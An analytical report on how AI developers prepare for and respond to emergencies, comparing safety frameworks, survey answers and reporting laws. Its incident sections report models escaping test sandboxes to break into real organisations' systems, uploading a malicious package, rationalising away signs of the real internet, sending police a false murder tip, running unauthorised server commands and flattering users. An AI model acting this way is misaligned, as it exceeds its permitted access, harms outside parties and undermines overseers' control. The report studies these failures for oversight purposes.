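Outsiders must judge how an AI company would handle an emergency mostly from its documents and its own statements. These cannot prove that the company is ready, but a document can commit it to something that others can check later. If thieves copied a model's weights, or users found a way to make the model help with a biological weapon, staff would need to know who could restrict or withdraw the model, how fast they had to act and what tools they had. They would probably do better if they had practised. The largest developers have published much less about these preparations than about the capabilities that would make a model dangerous.

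### Anthropic and OpenAI

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a table of capability thresholds and protections that fills five of its 21 pages. One threshold concerns AI that automates research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A footnote explains that if effective scale, which combines computing power with better algorithms, normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years of progress in one. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July.

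The policy does not describe in comparable detail what happens once something has gone wrong. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a deployment. But the policy does not specify who could withdraw a model overnight if neither of them could be reached, how long this should take, or whether anyone has tried it.

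Anthropic promised more in the May 2025 version of its policy. It said it would develop procedures for pausing training when a model reached a threshold, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). It also said, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." That version was also clearer about how the company would respond if it could not yet protect a dangerous model properly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some responses. If those were not enough, the company would replace the model with a less capable one, which amounts to a rollback.

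Anthropic may still hold exercises, even though the clause is missing. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet California's law, covers how it responds to safety incidents. The company deliberately limits the Responsible Scaling Policy to its most central measures and deals with other legal requirements elsewhere. Procedures for pausing training also matter less under the new policy, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause even if its competitors don't.

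However, stolen weights and severe jailbreaks are as dangerous as before, and dropping the promise to run exercises removed a commitment that an outsider could have checked. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover how well the measures work, but a reviewer could have established whether the exercises took place.

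Anthropic described its planned safeguards more fully in an October 2024 note that was still on its website in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Automated monitors, or outsiders rewarded for finding flaws, would detect a new jailbreak. Staff would patch it or, if they could not do so at once, change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. Difficult cases would go to human reviewers, and engineers would retrain the filters and test them against the new attack. The sequence is sensible, but Anthropic described the plans as non-binding and gave no timing for any of the steps.

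OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also devotes more space to dangers than to responses. It covers risks of incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Over four pages, it sorts capabilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

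The two pages on incident response summarise a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams, which investigate, contain the problem and look for its root cause. Afterwards they write a retrospective "if needed". Most organisations would follow the same steps in the same order. The summary does not specify who can order a model's withdrawal, set a deadline for any step before the report to the authorities, or mention a rehearsal.

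OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut down a model reliably. Its framework describes what a model might be able to do to escape human control, but doesn't specify how long OpenAI would need to shut down a model that didn't resist.

The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, said that the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff who advise the leadership on severe risks, would call for safety drills, and it recommended at least one a year. The 2026 framework does not mention drills. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has abandoned them, because the unpublished response plan may require them and because OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Readers cannot tell from the 2026 framework whether any drills ever took place.

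### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison across the industry. The researchers, from the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

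Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was in practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

| What the framework should describe | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
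| How the company decides whether to develop or release a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| What the company does in an incident | 75% (NVIDIA) | Five scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10% |

The companies therefore wrote much more clearly about decisions before a release than about emergencies. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, scored only 16% overall but had the highest score on incidents because it promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Stelling and colleagues credit no other company with such drills in their discussion of this criterion. xAI described its incident responses in more detail than most, but left itself discretion at every step.

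Google DeepMind and Meta were among the five companies that scored 10% or less on incidents, though both had written in much more detail about other topics. Meta scored 75% both for its rules on development and release and for defining the outcomes it wanted to prevent. It described scenarios such as an AI system that breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind scored 75% for specifying how well it would protect model weights at each level of capability.

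Both companies have since published newer versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, credits Meta's with more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, and Google DeepMind's with new material on manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. The institute still found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. That independence matters in an emergency because executives with the authority to stop a profitable product may also have the most to lose from stopping it.

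Anthropic scored 50% on incidents largely because of the clause about procedures, which its current policy omits. Stelling and colleagues did not score Anthropic's compliance framework, so the omission could mean that Anthropic now promises less or that it has moved the promise there.

The companies also scored poorly on describing threats, with a median of only 16% for identifying risks. Few published concrete scenarios, and none had a proper process for finding kinds of danger that nobody had thought of. Their thresholds are more precise than their response procedures, but most are vague by the standards of other industries. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them.

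The audit results are more discouraging, because an auditor could see the response plans that companies keep private. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, committed to a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. But SaferAI helped write that framework, as the researchers disclose. OpenAI scored 50% because it required outside checks of its security and some safeguards. Even so, an auditor who checks compliance could confirm that a company has a rota without finding out whether the people on it can carry out the plan.

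These scores measure what companies promise in public, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be better or worse. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A company with excellent engineers and a framework that promises little would score badly. Researchers in Israel scored hospitals on both their written procedures and their performance in drills, and hospitals with better procedures performed better. Nobody has published drill results for AI companies that could be compared with these scores.

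### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing readiness, because it includes a survey of companies about what they have tested. Five of the nine companies in the index responded: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. One question listed five elements of an emergency response for companies to tick if they had them in place. Z.ai ticked all five, while OpenAI answered in its own words.

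| Element | Z.ai | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling back a model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Can roll back rapidly worldwide, and did so once in 2025 |
| Restricting abilities such as web browsing worldwide, tested in the past year | Yes | Can restrict tools and other functions, no test mentioned |
| A full live drill or simulation in the past year | Yes | Not mentioned |
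| A formal plan with a threshold for action, a named commander and a round-the-clock rota | Yes | Formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas |
| A 24-hour protocol and government contacts for each type of risk | Yes | Not mentioned |

Tests for the two technical abilities had to include models used inside the company. This is a good requirement because an emergency could begin there. OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the survey that a model with strong hacking skills might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. It also described a system in which one AI model reviews the actions of the company's internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious ones. This improves detection, but OpenAI did not describe what staff do after an alert or how quickly they do it.

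As evidence that it could roll back a model, OpenAI cited a real case, its withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI wrote that this had happened "within the last year" in an earlier edition of the survey, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, and changed this to "last year" in the 2026 edition. The rollback took place in April 2025, so by the 2026 edition it fell outside the 12 months the survey asked about. OpenAI mentioned no later test.

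Anthropic answered with links to its Responsible Scaling Policy, compliance framework and transparency page. The policy link led to version 3.2, from April 2026. Anthropic's list of later changes doesn't mention incident procedures, so version 3.2 probably had none either, and the answer depends on the other two documents.

The published table shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, although both answered others. The survey offered "none of the above" as an option, so a blank does not necessarily mean that a company has none of the listed measures. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey.

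Z.ai has not published a safety framework, and a panel of seven experts gave it an overall grade of D-. Anthropic received the highest grade in the index, a C+. The grades cover 37 indicators, including research on AI safety, protection for whistleblowers and results on safety benchmarks. One indicator covers how companies have dealt with harms from their systems and another covers how they report incidents, but none is devoted to whether companies have tested their emergency response, so the overall grades don't measure how well prepared they are for an emergency. The institute credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave it an F for both risk assessment and governance.

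### Why a ticked box proves little

If Z.ai's answers are accurate, the company with no published framework has rehearsed more than its better-documented rivals have publicly confirmed. That would show that a company's safety documents can be a poor guide to its readiness. But the answers are only a self-report, like Edward Goodman's statement in Dallas that his hospital was well prepared for Ebola. Z.ai's published answer doesn't include the drill's date, scenario or rollback time. A company could also report a full live drill in good faith after a modest test, such as switching a test server to an older model on a quiet afternoon. Doing the same for millions of users would be much harder.

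Z.ai also releases the weights of many of its models. A rollback can change the model on the company's own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. For those models, even a perfect score on this question would not mean that the company could handle the hardest emergency, one involving downloaded copies.

There are also reasons to believe Z.ai. Engineers at large online services routinely return to an earlier version when an update fails, so the ability is common. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content promptly, adjust their models where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. A company under those rules has practical reasons to keep staff on call and to know which official to contact. Much of this practice would concern forbidden content rather than weapons or stolen model weights, but some of the same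 people and tools would be useful for both.

A missing tick is just as hard to interpret. A company's lawyers may prefer writing a careful paragraph to ticking a box that covers several claims at once. The item on plans, for instance, requires a formal document, a threshold, a named commander and a round-the-clock rota. OpenAI may have all four and still prefer to describe them in its own words.

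As an invented example, suppose that half of all AI companies could roll back a model within 12 hours. Half of those companies tick the survey box saying they can, and the rest leave it blank on legal advice. Of the companies that couldn't, 40% also tick it, because they have never tried and assume they could. A company that ticks the box then has a 56% chance of having the ability, and one that doesn't has a 45% chance. Before reading the survey, we would have said 50% for both. We learn little from an answer when unprepared companies are nearly as likely to give it as prepared ones.

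The survey's question is still better than most, because it specifies a time limit and a period for the tests. An auditor could ask Z.ai for the log of its rollback test and see whether the test took less than 12 hours. Nobody could check whether OpenAI meets its goal of responding in a "rapid, coordinated way", because OpenAI does not define "rapid".

In the survey, companies also reported how far they had put their frameworks into practice. OpenAI said implementation was in progress, while Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs. Companies that gave the latter answer were asked to list what was missing, but the published table shows no list from Anthropic or Meta. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented everything its framework required. That may be true, but a framework with few promises about incidents is easier to implement in full.

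### Duties to report and duties to respond

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to tell the authorities what happened. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours.

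The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must watch for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. They must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years.

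None of these rules requires a company to be able to restrict or withdraw a model within a set time. A developer could fail to stop an incident for ten days, report it on the eleventh and still meet California's ordinary reporting deadline. By contrast, Alaska's law after the Exxon Valdez spill required tanker operators to have the means to clean up a large spill, whether or not one ever happened.

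SB 53 requires a little more than reporting. A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which is why OpenAI's has a section with nearly that title. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The state could presumably penalise a company that promised a yearly drill and didn't hold one, but it would have much less to enforce if the company had promised only to respond as appropriate. The law therefore makes specific promises more valuable to the public, but it also exposes companies that make them to a greater risk of fines.

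Reporting duties can still build some capacity, because a company cannot notify the authorities within two days unless somebody notices the incident, judges its severity and knows whom to call at a weekend. The COVID-19 data suggest that better detection would be valuable. After a few dozen incidents, a regulator could also use the timelines in European reports to compare how long companies took to contain them, provided it allowed for how hard each incident was to contain and for incidents that companies never noticed.

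A separate gap is in how companies warn authorities about dangers they discover before any incident. The survey asked whether companies had a written policy of telling outside authorities when tests showed that a model was too risky to deploy. OpenAI answered that it had none. Google DeepMind pointed to its framework, which says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Early warning would give officials time to prepare, as New York did with its three weeks' notice from Dallas.

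The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under the new American and European laws approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The growth in documents is consistent with the scoring claim, but without drill records from before and after the laws, nobody can tell whether drills have suffered.

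### Why companies might publish so little

Security is the most obvious reason for saying little about emergency response. A thief who knew which alarms a company watches, how long its staff take to react at night, and which systems they shut down first could plan a theft around that information. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 note that it had balanced transparency against the need to protect "sensitive security details". Its current policy allows it to remove material from its risk reports if publication could reveal trade secrets, break the law, invade someone's privacy or help someone cause harm.

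The documents also differ in detail partly because they serve different purposes. A threshold expresses a judgement about how much risk the company may impose on everyone else, so the public has a strong interest in reading and debating it. A response plan is closer to a list of names, passwords and telephone numbers, which changes whenever someone leaves. Anthropic has also found that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid, and the same could be true of fixed instructions for an emergency that nobody has seen before. Detailed plans can also fail, as when oil reached the shore despite Alyeska's long equipment lists.

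These arguments justify withholding the plan, but they are much weaker reasons to conceal whether anyone has practised it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports how many mock attacks ended in failure while keeping the details secret. An AI company could report that it held two drills last year and restored an earlier model in three hours, without revealing which alarms it watches. Publishing a very slow recovery time might encourage an attacker, but the company could give that figure to a regulator in confidence.

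Companies already disclose some security details and withhold others. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards the company uses. Anthropic has disclosed that it planned to plant fake model weights to catch intruders, but not where it would put them. When Anthropic removes something from a risk report, it marks the gap and tries to give a brief reason. If it published its incident plan with removals marked and explained in the same way, readers would at least know which subjects the plan covers.

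The legal argument for leaving out detailed commitments is harder to answer. Stelling and colleagues accept that such commitments may expose a company to liability, but they think frameworks exist partly to hold companies accountable. Under SB 53, a company that promises a yearly drill and misses one may face a fine, while a competitor that promises nothing avoids that risk. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to run drills.

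## How AI companies have responded to real incidents

AI companies publish very little about their drills, so real incidents are the nearest substitute for an unannounced test. The dates in an incident's timeline show how long it took to notice the problem, stop it and tell those affected. Outsiders can also check whether the company had written about that kind of problem beforehand.

### OpenAI's flattering model

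On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this raised safety concerns, including about users' mental health and emotional dependence.

Two weeks before the update, OpenAI had already named the problem. The 11 April edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, had a rule against sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

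Staff watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see something was wrong. That night they made a quick partial fix by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version. The full rollback took about a day because they wanted to keep the service stable, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

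OpenAI's rollback of the update is good evidence that it can replace a model for all its users, but weaker evidence of how fast it could do so in an emergency. A rollback of about 24 hours would miss the 12-hour limit in the Future of Life Institute's survey, although staff might have moved faster if lives had depended on it. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, since anyone who opened ChatGPT could see it and many people complained in public. A fault that made the model more helpful to the few users interested in nerve agents would have been harder to notice, because those users would not have complained.

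The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first, short explanation as "relatively thin". He was much happier with the fuller one of 2 May, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", the review engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI promised in the fuller explanation to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

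On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching transcripts, the records of what a model writes and does, on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents. They sent warnings to the three affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two when they published an account on 30 July.

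In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 systems ran it before the library's security system removed it about an hour later.

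A week from first suspicion to publication is fast, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed it in about three months. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and its staff found the incidents within a day once they looked, so it already had much of what it needed to detect them. But it had no routine for checking the transcripts, and staff looked only after bad news from a competitor. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in, and Anthropic accepted that watching the logs in real time would have helped.

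The first search also missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR to examine. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported on 9 September that staff had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial set of notes on one of these cards, Anthropic had also urged early users of a model called Mythos Preview not to deploy it without monitoring. Anthropic was less careful with its own cybersecurity tests, which looked harmless because the companies in them were fictional. The company had foreseen the behaviour but had not considered that it could do damage during a test.

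In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. By September the company had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and, in their reasoning, had explained away clear signs that they were on the real internet. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Publishing within a week made this kind of mistake more likely, but the affected organisations were better off getting an early warning and a correction six weeks later than waiting until September for a perfect account.

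By 31 August, Anthropic had installed a system that blocks a model's attempts to get out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also simulated the incident with the malicious program. Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. When Anthropic tested its monitors, the new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but another type of monitor would have missed the incident that worried the company most.

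### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, five days before the search of transcripts began, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about the case, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes.

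The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the testing process and alerted the police on 7 October. Anthropic's report gives 8 October instead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

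Anthropic warned the police 81 days after the tip. It noticed after 72 days and took another nine to send the warning, which it said it did as soon as its technical review was complete. Nine days is a long time for a message that needed only a web address and a date, but sending it immediately would have shortened the delay by only about a tenth. Reporting deadlines usually start at discovery, so they would not have shortened the first 72 days.

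Anthropic had thought about what a model might do wrong on a live website. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting a form. The search in July did not help either, because it looked for models that had reached the internet from tests meant to be sealed off, and this test used live websites on purpose. New York's emergency departments had a similar problem in 2026, when staff asked patients about travel but a local duck was the source of the danger.

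The false tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never passed it on to investigators. As with the malicious program, the safeguard that worked belonged to someone other than the AI company.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip and three other kinds of unintended action. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House but did not name the organisations. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

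Anthropic also turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This was a substantial sacrifice, because a test without internet access is a poorer guide to how a model will behave with it. The decision suggests that the corrections made in August were too narrow. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that its new tools had blocked all the reported cases in tests. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases when it built the tools, so a better test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the engineers had not seen.

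| | GPT-4o update | Break-ins during tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 25 April 2025 | April 2026, with another in January | 18 July 2026 |
| Company noticed | By 27 April | 23–24 July, and August for the one in January | 28 September |
| Containment | Rollback from 28 April | All cybersecurity tests stopped on 23 July | Testing process shut down |
| Those affected learned of it | At once, by using ChatGPT | By 30 July for two organisations, later for the others | 7 October |
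| Full public account | 2 May | 30 July, revised on 9 September | 9 October |
| Named beforehand | Yes, in the Model Spec | Milder forms, in system cards | Similar actions, but not submitting forms |

OpenAI and Anthropic usually acted within days of noticing a problem. They took between two days and about seven months to notice, and were quickest with the only fault that customers could see. Customers can't report problems in internal tests, so a company has to find those itself.

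### Two models withdrawn by order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A developer can therefore remove its best products at short notice, even when customers are relying on them.

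The order tested only the last steps of a response. Nobody at Anthropic had to notice a danger, judge how serious it was or argue about the lost revenue, because the government had already made the decision. To learn how quickly Anthropic could act in an emergency, an investigator would want to know what time the order arrived and what time the last customer lost access.

Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't necessarily stop staff from using it. The break-ins and the false tip came from models that Anthropic was running itself, so a full test of withdrawal would include the company's own experiments and coding agents.

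At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of another model, GPT-5.6. Holding a model back is easier than withdrawing it later, because no one has built a business on it yet. It is also the kind of decision that safety frameworks are best suited to.

### Named threats that led to action

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. They addressed the risk that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had named long before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the safety tests that staff ran before the release in line with that policy. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the danger threshold, though it had not established this.

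One set of safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal, and the other limited what users could get from the model on a narrow set of subjects. Both had to be built before the release, so in this case writing down a threat came before an increase in response capacity. The substitution claim predicts the opposite, although nobody knows how much Anthropic would have built without a policy. The policy also let the company adjust its own target, and eight days before the release Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

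In 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. Safety frameworks had listed cyberattacks as a standard threat for years, and in this case the company gave up sales because of that threat. Developers can also limit a release for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, but the restriction did reduce the number of people who could misuse the model.

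The restriction dealt with dangerous customers, but it did not protect outsiders from the model when Anthropic itself was using it. Bot Mutiny describes one case from the October report that involved no customer. Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis and ended up running commands on a university's server without permission.

When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it used a more flexible safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that the system passes requests on certain cybersecurity and biology topics to a less powerful model and shows the user a notice. This works like a rollback for one user and one request. It happens in ordinary use, so engineers can find out whether it works without waiting for an emergency.

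These successes all came at a release. Before a launch, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the framework lists what to check. Nobody was similarly required to read the transcripts of a cybersecurity test in April 2026. Anthropic's record and the frameworks themselves are both stronger on releases than on incidents. A fixed date for reviewing internal tests, with a named person required to sign the result, might have exposed the break-ins sooner.

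### METR's review of the risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

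A company that is safe because its models can't yet do great harm will become less safe as they improve, unless its safeguards improve too. Alyeska went twelve years without a large oil spill in Prince William Sound, but that record gave little evidence of whether its booms would arrive in time. METR's agreement that the risk was low therefore doesn't rule out serious doubts about Anthropic's readiness.

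METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders rarely get to compare a safety document with the evidence behind it. METR looked at only one part of one company's report, so its finding does not show that every public report gives too favourable an impression.

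The finding fits the incidents. In its account of the break-ins, Anthropic had already conceded that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release checks, and that finding a model's most worrying behaviour in advance remained difficult. METR published its review six weeks later, and the two largely agree on the limits of testing. Anthropic was also frank about some failures in its risk report, which has a section on AI agents that ran unmonitored while they had access to sensitive resources, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

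An earlier exchange suggests that outside review can change what a company writes. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A revised argument is useful to readers, but it does not show whether Anthropic also changed its monitoring or staffing.

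### Which incidents become public

Companies decide most of what outsiders learn about their incidents. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing. Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Google says the model stopped each time.

Another incident became public because a government body had run the test. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, so both the tester and the developer had underestimated the danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*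 (2026) followed on 23 October, together with an independent report.

A company that searches hard and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic could report the first three break-ins only because its staff had searched about 141,000 test runs. A competitor that had never looked would have nothing to report, but its clean record would be weak evidence of safety. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor way to rank companies.

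The public also tends not to hear about incidents that companies handle well. Suppose a company's models misbehave 100 times in a year, staff stop 95 of the incidents within an hour, and the other five go unnoticed for two months. If the company publishes only those five, outsiders will conclude that it takes two months to notice any incident. The record could also make a company look better than it is, if the company published the incidents it caught early and never found the rest.

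Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosures in October but said they showed the need for credible third-party checks. METR has begun one under an agreement with Anthropic that covers the four break-ins. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. It gives METR's investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and allows employees to share confidential information with them. With this access, the investigators could count the incidents that staff caught in time as well as those they missed.

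These events were all mild compared with the emergencies that safety frameworks describe. Staff could end each one by restoring an older model or switching off a test, and no model interfered when they did. The record doesn't show how a company would cope if thieves copied a model's weights or a model worked against the people trying to shut it down.

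## How an AI company could test its readiness

Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, and nine more to warn the police. Delays like these are the best evidence outsiders have about how AI companies respond to trouble, but they exist only after something has gone wrong. A company could get the same kind of evidence sooner by staging a harmless incident and timing its staff's response.

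### What to measure

Seven measures would cover most of an emergency response. For each one, a company may already have a document that looks like evidence of good performance.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Document that people might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first warning sign until a person recognises a possible emergency | Description of the monitoring system |
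| Time to reach someone with authority | From noticing until someone who can order a shutdown answers | On-call rota |
| Time to decide | From that answer until a clear order | Thresholds in a safety framework |
| Time to contain | From the order until the model can do no further harm, inside or outside the company | Rollback procedure |
| Time to notify outsiders | From noticing until the authorities and those affected have the warning | Reporting policy and list of contacts |
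| Time to restore service | From containment until a safe version is running | Recovery plan |
| Share of past failures corrected | Faults that a retest no longer finds, divided by all faults found earlier | After-action report with every item ticked |

A company testing how quickly it responds to a warning sign has to start timing when the sign appears. If it starts when an engineer opens the alert, the results leave out the hours that the alert spent unread. The company should also report its slowest response time as well as the typical one, because a single slow response is enough for a thief to steal a model's weights.

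A company can measure how quickly it notifies outsiders against some legal deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These are maximums, and a business whose systems are under attack needs a warning much sooner. For containment, the nearest thing to a standard is the 12-hour limit for a rollback in the Future of Life Institute's survey.

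Staff can't recognize an emergency promptly unless they know what counts as one. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, an engineer may read an alert within a minute but file it as a routine bug.

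*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives one possible definition of an incident. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would write a "national security case" setting out its claims about the system. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell the government within 24 hours. For example, if the company had claimed that its test environments had no internet access, discovering an open connection would count, even if no model had used it. The definition would include many small events, so the company would need a higher threshold for waking executives at night.

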